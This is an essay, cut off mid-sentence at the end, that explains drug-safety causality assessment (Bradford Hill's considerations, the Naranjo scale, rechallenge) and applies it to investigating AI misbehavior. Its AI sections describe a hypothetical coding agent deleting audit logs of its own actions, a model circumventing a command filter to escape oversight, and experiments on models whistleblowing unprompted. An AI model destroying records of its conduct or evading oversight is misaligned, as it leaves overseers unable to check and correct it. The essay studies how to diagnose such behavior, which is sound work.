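# Causality assessment of adverse drug events, applied to reports of AI misbehavior

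## What it means to say that a drug, or a model's disposition, caused one event

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2025) defines causality assessment as evaluating how likely it is that a medicine caused a harmful event "in a specific individual", and notes that assessors usually follow an established algorithm. Drug companies, regulators and doctors do this routinely, because a patient who falls ill after taking a drug may have fallen ill for some other reason. People who investigate AI systems now face a similar problem. When a model does something harmful, they have to work out whether the model tends to act that way or whether something in its surroundings led it to do so.

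### A rash with two possible causes

A 15-year-old girl in Portugal came to an emergency department after seven days of fever and a severe sore throat. She had been taking the antibiotic amoxicillin-clavulanate for three days without improvement. She tested positive for infectious mononucleosis, which the Epstein-Barr virus causes, and the doctors stopped the antibiotic. Five days later she returned with an itchy rash on her face, trunk and limbs. *Amoxicillin-Induced Hypersensitivity Versus Viral Exanthem in Epstein-Barr Virus Infection* (Viegas, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) describes her case and those of two other adolescents.

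The antibiotic is the more obvious cause of her rash, which followed her first-ever course, but the virus also causes rashes. According to Viegas and colleagues, a viral rash typically appears four to six days into the illness and an amoxicillin rash three to ten days into the treatment. People start antibiotics because they already feel ill, so the illness and the treatment begin within days of each other, and the periods when each rash could appear overlap.

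Taken at face value, those windows slightly favor the drug as the cause, since the girl was past the sixth day of her illness when the rash appeared. But this evidence is thin, because the published narrative places the rash on the fourth day of treatment, while the summary table places it four days after treatment ended. The review *Drug-Induced vs. Viral Maculopapular Exanthem* gives a later window for drug rashes, 5 to 21 days, which would make the first date too early for the drug and the second about right. Another patient in the series, a boy of 16, had a faint rash on his trunk before his first dose and a much more dramatic one on the ninth day of amoxicillin. He had previously taken the drug without trouble.

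Anci, Braun and colleagues (2021) write in *Viral Infections and Cutaneous Drug-Related Eruptions* that telling a viral rash from a drug allergy by clinical signs is "very difficult, and often impossible". They report that when patients develop a mild rash or hives during treatment, mainly with antibiotics, a full allergy work-up confirms an allergy in only 7–20%. In one study of 88 children with such rashes, researchers found a virus in about two thirds of those who later tolerated the drug being tested.

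So in a typical child, the virus is the more likely cause. In this girl, though, the drug seems to have been the cause, because when doctors gave her amoxicillin again eleven weeks later, a rash appeared on the fourth day. The other two adolescents also reacted when doctors retested them. Viegas and colleagues chose their cases from patients already diagnosed with amoxicillin hypersensitivity, so three positive tests out of three can't be used to estimate how often the drug is to blame. They do show that it sometimes is, in cases where doctors have traditionally blamed the virus.

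### Events, reactions and two kinds of causal claim

When the girl returned to the hospital, her rash was an adverse event. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026, applies that term to any "untoward medical occurrence" in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine contributed to it. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, gives the example of a patient on a new drug who falls. The fall is an adverse event even if a loose carpet caused it.

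An adverse drug reaction is narrower than an adverse event because it is a harmful response to the drug itself, but definitions vary in how strictly they apply this. The European guideline requires only that a causal link be "at least a reasonable possibility", and for reporting purposes it counts any spontaneously reported event as a reaction, even when the reporter has no view about the cause. This is sensible for a regulator who wants to hear of suspicions early, but it means that the "reactions" in a database are largely suspicions. UMC complains that people use the term loosely and would reserve it for a late stage of analysis. In this stricter sense, a reaction is an adverse event that someone has judged, through causality assessment, that the drug caused.

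An assessor might be making either of two causal claims. A claim of general causation says that a drug can cause a type of event, such as that amoxicillin sometimes causes rashes, while a claim of individual causation says that the drug caused one particular event, such as this girl's rash. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two, and its framework assesses whether a drug is likely to be causing the event in the patient population. Assessors also use different tools for the two claims. For a series of similar reports, UMC's *Clinical assessment* page prescribes the considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. For single reports, assessors can use the WHO-UMC categories (a verbal scale of likelihood) or the Naranjo score (a questionnaire).

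If amoxicillin caused this rash, then amoxicillin can cause rashes, but the fact that it can doesn't show that it caused this one. In practice, assessors use each kind of knowledge to inform the other, and a handful of cases can sometimes support a general conclusion. *Trust but Verify*, an account by Ball, Talal and colleagues of drug-safety work at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis. Experts attributed a brain disease, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, to the drug after only a few cases, because the disease is very rare, the drug could plausibly suppress the immune system, and the patients carried the infectious agent that causes the disease. Rashes in feverish teenagers are not rare in this way, so a few cases would be weaker evidence that amoxicillin causes them.

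### The missing comparison

Individual causation depends on a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. An antibiotic was a cause of a girl's rash if she would not have developed the rash had she not taken the drug and everything else had stayed the same.

She took the drug, so nobody can observe what would have happened that week if she had had the same infection and not taken it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomized trial gets around it by comparing groups, which gives an answer for the average patient. A case report has no control group, and Ball and colleagues say that assessors still rely mainly on global introspection, meaning an expert's overall judgment without a fixed scoring rule.

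It is instructive to see how far group figures can go. Viegas and colleagues cite a study in which 29.5% of mononucleosis patients on amoxicillin developed a rash, against 23% of those who took no antibiotic. Suppose that the two groups were otherwise alike and that the drug never prevents a rash. Then of every 29.5 rashes among treated patients, 23 would have appeared anyway, and the drug made the difference in the remaining 6.5:

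(29.5 − 23) / 29.5 ≈ 22%

On those figures, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the drug caused a treated patient's rash. *Amoxicillin rash in patients with infectious mononucleosis* reports rash rates of 4.2–13% without any drug and 27.8–69% with amoxicillin, which put the chance anywhere from 53% to 94%. If the drug prevents some rashes while causing others, the true share is higher than the calculation suggests, because the prevented rashes offset some of the caused ones. The calculation also can't identify which patients' rashes the drug caused, so an assessor needs facts about the girl herself to judge her case.

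The virus and the drug may also work together. Anci and colleagues describe the possibility that the infection primes the immune system and the antibiotic then sets it off. Such a rash would not have occurred if either the virus or the drug had been absent. Both are causes, and no further fact would make one of them the "real" cause. A consensus paper on allergy testing, *“Delabeling” by direct provocation testing in children and adolescents*, points out that such a rash is unlikely to come back without the combination. So even if a child later takes the drug safely, the drug may have helped cause the earlier rash.

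Doctors come closest to the missing comparison by changing the same patient's exposure at a later time. Dechallenge means stopping or reducing the suspected drug and seeing whether the event subsides. Under the standard definition in CISMeF's *Positive Dechallenge Response*, an entry in a French terminology catalogue, partial improvement counts as well as complete improvement. Rechallenge means giving the drug again and seeing whether the event returns. Hammad and colleagues give rechallenge much more weight than dechallenge, because many conditions come and go by themselves and any treatment for the symptoms makes a dechallenge harder to interpret.

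The girl's dechallenge provides almost no evidence about whether the antibiotic caused her rash. Her doctors had stopped the drug either around the time the rash began or days earlier, depending on which dating is used, and she then improved on antihistamines. Her rechallenge is much stronger evidence, particularly because the acute infection should have been over by then. But it took place in a different week, so what happened the first time still has to be inferred from it.

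### An agent that deletes files

Consider an invented report about an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating software tools:

> On Tuesday night a coding agent was tidying our build server. The operator had told it to free up disk space and "clear out anything we don't need". The disk tool hit an error on one folder and listed it as empty. The agent deleted the folder, which held our audit logs, including the record of the agent's own actions that week.

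An alarmed engineer will conclude that the model destroyed the evidence against it, while a calmer one will blame a vague instruction and a faulty tool. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a similar example, a model that deletes the code meant to monitor it, to argue that the right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a person's approval should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

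The report raises three questions, and it is easy to answer one of them and believe one has answered another.

The model, a scheduled clean-up script or an engineer on the same account could have removed the folder. A complete transcript, which records the model's instructions, reasoning, actions and the results it saw, will usually show whether the model did it.

Language models' output normally involves some chance, so a model that deleted the folder once may, if put in the same position again, delete it nearly every time or once in a thousand runs.

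One possible cause of the deletion is a disposition, which is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. This is different from an ability. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that determining whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity is a much harder scientific problem than testing what they can do. A disposition doesn't have to be sinister. *Model Incrimination* (2026) attributes the shortcuts of one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to a disposition towards less effortful courses of action. The file-deleting agent might tend to destroy records of its own conduct, or it might merely tend to act before checking. *Model Incrimination* and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* both say that a bad action alone cannot establish misalignment, which the essay defines as knowingly going against what the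 user intended.

The rival explanations for the deletion are alternative causes, like the girl's infection. The phrase "anything we don't need" is ambiguous, and the tool reported a full folder as empty. The model may also have taken the server for a game or a test and played along, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in an investigation that the essay describes. Or a user may have asked for the deletion. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, classifies that last case as "harmful compliance", separate from cases in which a model pursues its own motivations.

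How often the deletion recurs does not by itself show which of these explanations is correct. A sufficiently misleading instruction could make a model delete the folder on every run even if the model has no tendency to destroy records elsewhere, while a real disposition might lead to deletion in only one run out of eight.

### Three experiments

Unlike a doctor with a patient, an AI investigator can put the model back into the situation as it was before the event, if someone saved enough of that situation. Three experiments rely on this ability.

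Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, usually many times, and counting how often it acts the same way. It resembles rechallenge, except that the girl's infection had passed when her doctors gave her the drug again, while the vague instruction and the broken tool are still present when the model is resampled. Resampling therefore shows how often the behavior recurs in the same situation, but not whether the model's disposition caused it.

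Context ablation means removing or changing one part of what the model sees and measuring how its behavior changes. It resembles dechallenge, with part of the context in place of the drug.

Model substitution means putting a different or differently trained model into the same situation. It resembles switching a patient from the suspected drug to another while the illness stays the same.

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson used all three on a case of whistleblowing. They asked models to improve a company's funding email and put a legal review among the company's documents. The review showed that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem or otherwise raised the alarm in 65% of runs. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, and to 35% when they removed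 only the ethically charged content.

The calculation from the rash study applies here too. A fall from 65% to 35% suggests that the ethical content made the difference in a little under half of the whistleblowing runs, but there is no way to tell which ones. A fall to zero is far more informative. If the behavior never occurs without the surveillance material, every run in which it occurred depended on that material, so we can answer the counterfactual question even for a single run. We can't make that inference about rashes in mononucleosis, because so many patients get one without the drug.

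Kimi K2.5 cited many motives at once when it justified its actions, and ethical concern was not the one it cited most. In the experiments, however, removing the ethical content had the largest effect. An investigator who had read only the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, could easily have ranked the motives wrongly.

When another model, DeepSeek v3.2, was substituted in the same setting, it never blew the whistle. The behavior therefore needed both the surveillance document and something about Kimi K2.5, much as some rashes need both a virus and an antibiotic. A disposition and something else can both be causes of one event, and the remaining question is how far the tendency extends. Aditya and Gerson changed the recipient of the email and found rates ranging from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords, with 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator.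 A general urge to expose wrongdoing is hard to reconcile with these differences. They think the recipient's financial stake in the company matters.

For the deleted audit logs, an investigator would resample from the moment before the deletion, then repair the disk tool, then tighten the instruction. An especially informative test would be to fill the folder with records of some other program's activity. If the agent deletes those just as readily, it is much less likely that it deleted the audit logs to hide its own actions. Results from substituting other models are harder to interpret. If every model deletes the folder, the most likely cause is the server setup, although models with similar training could share a tendency to delete it. If only one model does, the cause is more likely to lie in that model, but it may just be worse than the others at reading an error message.

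## Bradford Hill's nine considerations

A single report like the one about the girl's rash is seldom enough for a drug-safety warning. Once similar reports have accumulated, assessors ask whether the drug can cause the reaction at all, which is the question of general causation. Many organize their answer around a list that Austin Bradford Hill drew up for another purpose.

Hill had studied smoking and lung cancer with Richard Doll. He presented the list in January 1965, at the first meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine's Section of Occupational Medicine, and published the lecture as *The Environment and Disease* (1965). His subject was illness at work. Investigators would find that people exposed to some dust or oil fell ill more often than others, and Hill asked when they could move from that association to "a verdict of causation". He assumed that chance could not explain the association,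 and proposed nine aspects of it to consider.

### The nine and Hill's examples

Hill put the strength of the association first. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. A doubling could easily come from something that tends to go with smoking, such as diet or lack of exercise. Any other cause of a tenfold difference would have to be so closely tied to smoking that investigators should have noticed it.

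Consistency means that different people have found the association in different places and by different methods. Advisers to the US Surgeon General had found the link between smoking and lung cancer in 36 separate inquiries. Hill cared more about variety than number, because an exact repetition also repeats any mistake in the original. Suppose researchers compare how many ulcer patients and hernia surgery patients in hospital have had a recent domestic crisis. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation, so crises will look like a cause of ulcers however often researchers repeat the study.

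An association is specific when the exposure goes with one kind of harm and not with others. Hill's example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national rates, about one would have died of lung cancer and fewer than one of nasal sinus cancer. Other cancers killed 11, against an expected 10 or 11, and all other causes killed 67, against an expected 72. If these men had simply been less healthy than average, they should have died more often of other causes too. But Hill warned against insisting on specificity, because one source can cause several diseases. Milk, for example, can carry scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid.

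Temporality concerns the order of events. If workers in some trade often have tuberculosis, the work may promote infection, or people who already have the disease may choose that kind of work.

A biological gradient, or dose-response curve, exists when more exposure brings more illness. Among doctors who didn't smoke, 0.07 per 1,000 died of lung cancer each year. The figure was 0.57 for those who smoked 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15–24 and 2.27 for 25 or more.

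A causal claim is plausible if a known biological mechanism could produce the effect. Hill found plausibility helpful but did not require it, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a passenger on an emigrant ship to blame vermin for his typhus, although body lice do spread typhus. Coherence requires only that the claim not seriously conflict with established facts about the disease. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer, for instance, fits the fact that lung cancer had become more common as smoking had.

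Hill used "experiment" to mean changing the exposure and seeing whether the illness becomes rarer, and he thought this could provide the strongest support for causation. The nickel refinery had run such an experiment by accident when it made certain changes in 1923, long before anyone recognized a hazard. No man who joined after that year had developed nasal cancer.

Hill's last consideration was analogy. He argued that once doctors knew that thalidomide and rubella harm unborn children, they should accept weaker evidence that another drug or virus does the same.

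### Why Hill refused to call them rules

Hill called the nine considerations "viewpoints", though later writers usually call them "criteria". He said that none could "bring indisputable evidence for or against" a causal claim, and he knew of exceptions to most of them and gave several himself. He meant them to help decide whether any other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect does, or better.

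He also said that none of the nine was indispensable. Temporality is, however, because an effect can't come before its cause. Aronson (2018), in *When I use a word . . . Austin Bradford Hill’s viewpoints*, accepts temporality alone as a true criterion, and Lucas and McMichael, in *Association or causation*, call it the only necessary one. This view corrects Hill, but some accounts attribute it to him. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) says he exempted temporality from his remark, which he did not do.

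Even temporality is a strict test only of individual causation. Rothman and Greenland (2005) point out in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that an exposure did not cause an outcome that came before it, but may still cause that outcome in other instances. In the Portuguese series, amoxicillin can't have caused the faint rash that the boy had before his first dose, but it could have caused the dramatic rash that followed.

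Hill also avoided fixed rules because the evidence people need before they act depends on the consequences of being wrong. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because a mistake would do no great harm. He would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they like.

### From populations to one patient

Hill's "decisive question" was whether changing the exposure would change the frequency of the illness. Only a group has a frequency of illness, so his considerations were made for populations. In *Causal Association in Pharmacovigilance and Pharmacoepidemiology*, Shakir and Layton (2002) proposed using them for drugs as well, because they found evaluations of drug-safety signals inconsistent and sometimes poor. A signal is a strong enough suspicion of a new causal link to be worth checking.

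Assessors at UMC first examine and summarize the individual reports, then search the literature, and then decide whether the combined evidence is strong enough to communicate as a signal. They use Hill's considerations only for the series of reports. The WHO-UMC system for single reports takes into account the patient's clinical history and how well the reporter documented it.

A series of reports still differs from the populations Hill had in mind, because many events go unreported and companies estimate the number of patients largely from sales. Hammad and colleagues describe a rough substitute for strength, the ratio of the reporting rate to the background rate of the illness. In their example, doctors confirmed five cases of a rare clotting disorder among roughly 30,000 patients on an unnamed drug, or about 18 per 100,000, against a background rate of 4 per 100,000. If the drug had no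 effect, the chance of seeing five or more cases was 0.005. Publicity or lawsuits can inflate the ratio by prompting people to report, so Hammad and colleagues would check for both before relying on it.

Strength and consistency can't be assessed in a single patient, since both require a comparison across people. Specificity mostly can't be either, and a gradient can appear only if the patient's dose changed. Hammad and colleagues list six kinds of patient-level evidence: rechallenge, dechallenge, a plausible mechanism, the time to onset, alternative causes and any known effect of the drug's class. In Hill's terms, that leaves temporality, experiment, plausibility and analogy, and coherence could reasonably be added.

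A known mechanism or class effect is evidence that the drug can cause such an event, but only timing and experiment (dechallenge or rechallenge) provide much evidence about whether it did so in a particular patient. Assessors rely heavily on the same two considerations even when they evaluate a series of reports. Sartori, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *Signals of Adverse Drug Reactions Communicated by Pharmacovigilance Stakeholders*, found that temporality and dechallenge or rechallenge supported most published signals.

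Strength can still inform a single case indirectly. The earlier calculation for amoxicillin rashes amounts to

(R − 1) / R

where R is the rate among people who took the drug divided by the rate among those who didn't. When R is 10 the result is 90%, and when R is 2 it is exactly half, so the drug is as likely as not to have caused a given patient's illness. This is probably why English courts, as Aronson reports, typically treat an odds ratio of 2 as the watershed (for rare events, the odds ratio is close to R). One court held that the link between third-generation contraceptive pills and inflamed, clotted veins was unproven because the ratio fell below 2.

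### Cisapride and the heart

Cisapride, a heartburn drug that speeds up gut movement, went on sale in the United States in September 1993. By April 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received 34 reports of torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, and 23 of a prolonged QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to torsade de pointes. *Cisapride and fatal arrhythmia* (Wysowski and Bacsanyi, 1996) recorded four deaths among these patients. By the end of 1999 the FDA knew of 341 patients with such heart problems, 80 of whom had died (Wysowski, Corken and colleagues, 2001, *Postmarketing reports of QT prolongation and ventricular arrhythmia in association with cisapride*).

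*Application of the Bradford Hill Criteria* (Perrio, Voss and Shakir, 2007) sorted the evidence from 70 publications under Hill's headings. The epidemiological studies had failed to show an association, so strength in Hill's sense was missing. One of them, *The risk of serious cardiac arrhythmias among cisapride users*, found no link in British and Canadian patients but could not rule out an increase in risk. Drug-induced torsade de pointes affects between one in 12,000 and one in 120,000 patients, so a study of 40,000 users would find about three cases at most and quite possibly none. Perrio and colleagues instead based strength on the case reports and the known mechanism, arguing that such events are otherwise rare. This stretches Hill's term, but the reasoning is sound for a rare event.

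Evidence for the other considerations was easier to find. Reports came from different populations (consistency), though the results of clinical studies conflicted, and the events had a recognizable clinical and electrical pattern (specificity). Patients developed the problem after starting cisapride, increasing the dose or adding an interacting drug (temporality). Perrio and colleagues also found a biological gradient, both with higher doses of cisapride and with interacting drugs that slow its breakdown and so act like a larger dose.

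Cisapride blocks hERG, a potassium channel that heart cells use to recover electrically after each beat. This mechanism makes the causal claim plausible and coherent with the physiology of the heart. Other drugs that block the channel also disturb heart rhythm, which supports the claim by analogy. The experimental evidence included laboratory results and patients with positive dechallenges or rechallenges. Hill's own kind of experiment, checking whether preventive action reduces the harm, was less helpful. After letters warned US doctors about interactions in 1995 and 1998, they prescribed fewer dangerous combinations, but reports of arrhythmia did not fall substantially. This is only weak evidence against the drug's role, because warnings also encourage doctors to report.

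Most of the 341 patients had other risk factors. Where the risk factor was a drug that raised the level of cisapride, it contributed to cisapride's harm and was not an alternative cause. Other patients had no identified risk factor. In early 2000 the FDA told doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*), and the manufacturer stopped selling it in the United States later that year. The drug-information service CredibleMeds now routinely applies Hill's considerations, in its *Process for Assigning Risk*, to judge which medicines can cause the same arrhythmia.

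### Criticisms and replies

The nine headings made the cisapride evidence look more varied than it was. Most of it came from the case reports or from studies of the hERG channel, and each of these appeared under several headings. The case for causation was convincing because the two sources were independent, which a count of satisfied headings would not show.

Some papers still count how many criteria are met. *The atypical antipsychotics and sexual dysfunction* checks each criterion in a table and concludes that "most of the criteria have been met". It did not count temporality as met because the database lacked information on dechallenge and rechallenge, but temporality concerns whether the drug came before the event. *The physical activity paradox and all-cause mortality* (2026) grades every criterion from a minus to a double plus. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism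 disorders* (2026) uses the framework more carefully, as a qualitative guide to plausibility, and does not claim to establish causation.

Hill assigned no weights, so a checklist gives a loose analogy the same weight as a positive rechallenge. Aronson partly fixes this by asking separately what the presence and the absence of each consideration would show. For example, correct timing adds little support for causation, but wrong timing almost rules it out. Hammad and colleagues suggest qualitative weights but reject numerical scores, because a score assumes that pieces of evidence simply add up.

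Rothman and Greenland give counterexamples to almost all of Hill's considerations. Later-born children are more likely to have Down syndrome, and the association is strong and graded, but birth order doesn't cause it. Mothers are older when they have later children, and the mother's age explains the link. Experiments can also mislead. Draining swamps reduces malaria because it removes the mosquitoes, but someone who blamed swamp gas would have predicted the same result.

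They call specificity invalid as a general rule, since one cause often has many effects. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* also describes it as hard to apply to drugs, and gives the link between quinolone antibiotics and tendon rupture as one of few examples. Yet Rothman and Greenland, like Lucas and McMichael, accept a narrower version from the epidemiologist Noel Weiss, in which the causal claim predicts where an effect should be absent. For example, cycle helmets should prevent head injuries but not broken legs. If helmet wearers also break fewer legs, they are probably just more careful riders.

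Cisapride passes this narrower test. Tack, Camilleri and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic review*, compared it with seven related gut drugs and found reports of QT prolongation only for cisapride, which blocks hERG. Tegaserod, one of the seven, had reports of ischaemia (restricted blood supply), which may come from its action on other receptors. Several of the seven were still in development, so fewer patients had taken them, but the pattern is what we would expect if blocking hERG causes QT prolongation.

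Critics disagree more sharply about analogy. Rothman and Greenland think inventive scientists "can find analogies everywhere", while Aronson counts similar effects from similar treatments as strong evidence. The cisapride case suggests that an analogy is about as strong as the evidence for a shared mechanism.

Ward's *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* offers the best general defense of the considerations. It argues that they fail as rules of deduction or induction but are useful for finding the best explanation of the evidence, which is close to what Hill asked of them. This approach leaves much to the assessor's judgment. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects* (2026), which applies the considerations to weight-loss and diabetes drugs, concedes that such evaluations are "narrative and interpretative".

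### Questions for a set of AI reports

Suppose that several companies report coding agents, built on different models, that deleted logs of their own actions. The suspected cause is a disposition to destroy such records. Hill's considerations suggest these questions:

- Strength: How much more often do these models delete the logs than other models do in the same position?
- Consistency: Do the deletions occur with different tools, instructions and companies, or do all the reports involve the same faulty disk tool?
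- Specificity: Do the agents spare logs of other programs' activity?
- Temporality: Had each agent learned what the folder held before it deleted it?
- Gradient: Do deletions become more frequent as the logs become more incriminating?
- Plausibility: Could anything in the models' training have rewarded hiding mistakes?
- Coherence: Does the suspicion fit the rest of the transcripts, including any in which the agents admitted errors freely?
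- Experiment: Do the deletions stop when investigators repair the tool or clarify the instruction?
- Analogy: Have similarly trained models concealed evidence in other settings?

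## The Naranjo algorithm

For a single report, assessors often use the Naranjo algorithm, a ten-question form that a group in Toronto published in 1981. Doctors still include its score in case reports.

### Six raters and 63 cases

Assessors already classified suspected reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful, and each label had a written definition. A "probable" reaction followed the drug after a reasonable time, matched a recognized response to it, improved when the patient stopped the drug, and could not reasonably be explained by the patient's own condition. Experts still often disagreed about which label to give a case.

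Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, measured the disagreement. They drew 63 suspected reactions at random from those that five medical journals had published in 1978, and two physicians and four pharmacists labeled each one independently. Pairs of raters chose the same label between 38% and 63% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so the group also calculated kappa, which removes it:

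(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the paper's abstract, kappa for the six raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. The paper's table of rater pairs gives slightly narrower ranges, 41% to 57% for raw agreement and 0.21 to 0.37 for kappa. The pair that agreed on 41% of cases would have agreed on about 25% by chance, so its kappa was (0.41 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.21.

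Other researchers had already written more detailed procedures, but clinicians rarely used them, perhaps because they took too long. The Toronto group therefore wrote ten short questions and assigned points to the answers. Six weeks after the first round, the same raters used the questions to score the same 63 cases in a new order. Agreement between raters rose to between 83% and 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86. In a third round about four months later, each rater put 80% to 97% of the cases in the same category as in the second. Three hospital doctors who scored 28 new cases ranked them similarly, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87.

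This is a large improvement, but the study design probably makes the scale look more reliable than it is. Nobody rated the cases a second time with the old definitions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing the cases again. The raters also used fewer categories in the second round. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from a little over a quarter to more than two fifths, which happens when most cases fall into the same one or two categories. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the raters were still agreeing about coarser distinctions. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) reports a kappa of only 0.45 when seven investigators in Liverpool scored 40 hospital cases in children.

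Naranjo and colleagues noted that raters who agree "could also all be wrong". No test could establish which of the 63 events the drugs had caused, so they looked for indirect evidence that the scale was valid. The raters' categories matched the consensus of three experts in 79% to 84% of cases, and the scores correlated well (0.82) with those from an earlier, longer algorithm. Events that definitely had other causes received negative scores. But all three experts were among the paper's authors, so their agreement with the raters mostly shows that other people can use the scale to reproduce its designers' judgments.

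### The ten questions

The points below follow the worksheet *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*.

| Question | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
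| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did the drug reach a known toxic level in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
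| 10. Did any objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The total can range from −4 to +13. A total of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Question 1 is about general causation, and the remaining questions are about the patient. The instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-induced liver injury, allow a "yes" to question 1 if at least two published reports describe the reaction in detail or a reliable source, such as the package insert, lists it.

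Question 2 tests Hill's criterion of temporality, but only the order of events. The answer is "no" only if the event began before the first dose, so a rash after three days and a rash after three years both score two points. Questions 3 and 4 cover dechallenge and rechallenge. Improvement doesn't count under question 3 if it followed a nonspecific treatment, such as the Portuguese girl's antihistamines.

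Question 5 is whether other causes could have produced the event on their own, so something that only makes a patient more vulnerable to the drug, such as poor kidney function, does not count. Question 6 is whether the event also returns when the patient only believes the drug has been restarted, which would suggest that expectation or coincidence explains it.

Questions 7 and 8 test for a biological gradient within one person. In question 9, the patient's history serves as an accidental rechallenge. Question 10 is the only one with no bearing on the cause. A nurse's note of a visible rash confirms the rash, but the virus could have caused it as easily as the drug.

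### Scoring a swollen lip

*Isolated Lip Angioedema Associated With Spironolactone* (Hosein, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 74-year-old woman whose upper lip swelled to two or three times the size of the lower one. A cardiologist had prescribed spironolactone, a heart and blood-pressure drug, about a year earlier, but she had started taking it daily only a month before the swelling. Her doctors stopped the drug, and the swelling was much smaller after a week and gone after two. They did not give her the drug again, because a second reaction might have blocked her airway.

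The table gives their published answers, then the total that would result from changing that one answer and leaving the other nine alone.

| Question | Answer | Points | Total if this answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | No | 0 | Yes: 7 |
| 2. Event followed drug | Yes | +2 | Unknown: 4 (possible); no: 3 (possible) |
| 3. Improved after stopping | Yes | +1 | No or unknown: 5 |
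| 4. Returned on rechallenge | Not done | 0 | Yes: 8; no: 5 |
| 5. Alternative causes | No | +2 | Unknown: 4 (possible); yes: 3 (possible) |
| 6. Returned on placebo | Not done | 0 | No: 7; yes: 5 |
| 7. Toxic drug level | Not done | 0 | Yes: 7 |
| 8. Changed with dose | Not known | 0 | Yes: 7 |
| 9. Earlier similar reaction | No | 0 | Yes: 7 |
| 10. Objective evidence | Yes | +1 | No or unknown: 5 |
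| **Total** | | **6 (probable)** | |

The case would stay "probable" if any single answer changed, except the answer to question 2 or question 5. Even a positive rechallenge, the most persuasive evidence possible, would raise the total only to 8. Nobody could seriously dispute the answer to question 2, since the swelling plainly came after the drug.

So the grade depends on question 5, where the published answer of "no" looks generous. A shortage of a blood protein called C1-esterase inhibitor can cause the same kind of swelling. Tests for the shortage were unavailable. Hosein and colleagues ran a related test, which was normal, but they acknowledge that it cannot completely exclude the shortage. Under the LiverTox instructions, "no" requires a systematic and complete search for other causes, and an incomplete search counts as "unknown". On that reading, the woman scores 4 and her reaction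 is only "possible".

Other doctors have answered the question more strictly. *Probable everolimus-associated severe colitis with hematochezia* (2026) describes a patient whose bowel became inflamed during treatment with a cancer drug. Some tests for infection were unavailable in this case too, so the doctors scored question 5 as uncertain, which gives no points, and reached a total score of 5.

In a third case from the same year, a different answer to question 5 would have raised the grade. Alanazi and Alanazi (2026), in *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, report on a man who became depressed after an increase in his dose of a diabetes drug, and again when he restarted it. They looked for other explanations and found none plausible, but gave no points for question 5, and their total was 7. If they had answered "no", as Hosein and colleagues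 did, the total would have been 9, or "definite". However, they warn that the second episode is hard to interpret, because he restarted the drug before his body had cleared the earlier doses.

Naranjo and colleagues found in 1981 that question 5 caused more disagreement than any other, and that the pharmacists chose "unknown" more readily than the physicians did. The disagreement matters because answering "no" scores three points more than answering "yes", and the "probable" band is only four points wide.

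### Why "definite" is so rare

Most patients never take the drug again, never receive a placebo, never have a drug level measured and never change dose before stopping. Without those four pieces of evidence, questions 4, 6, 7 and 8 contribute nothing, and the highest possible total is

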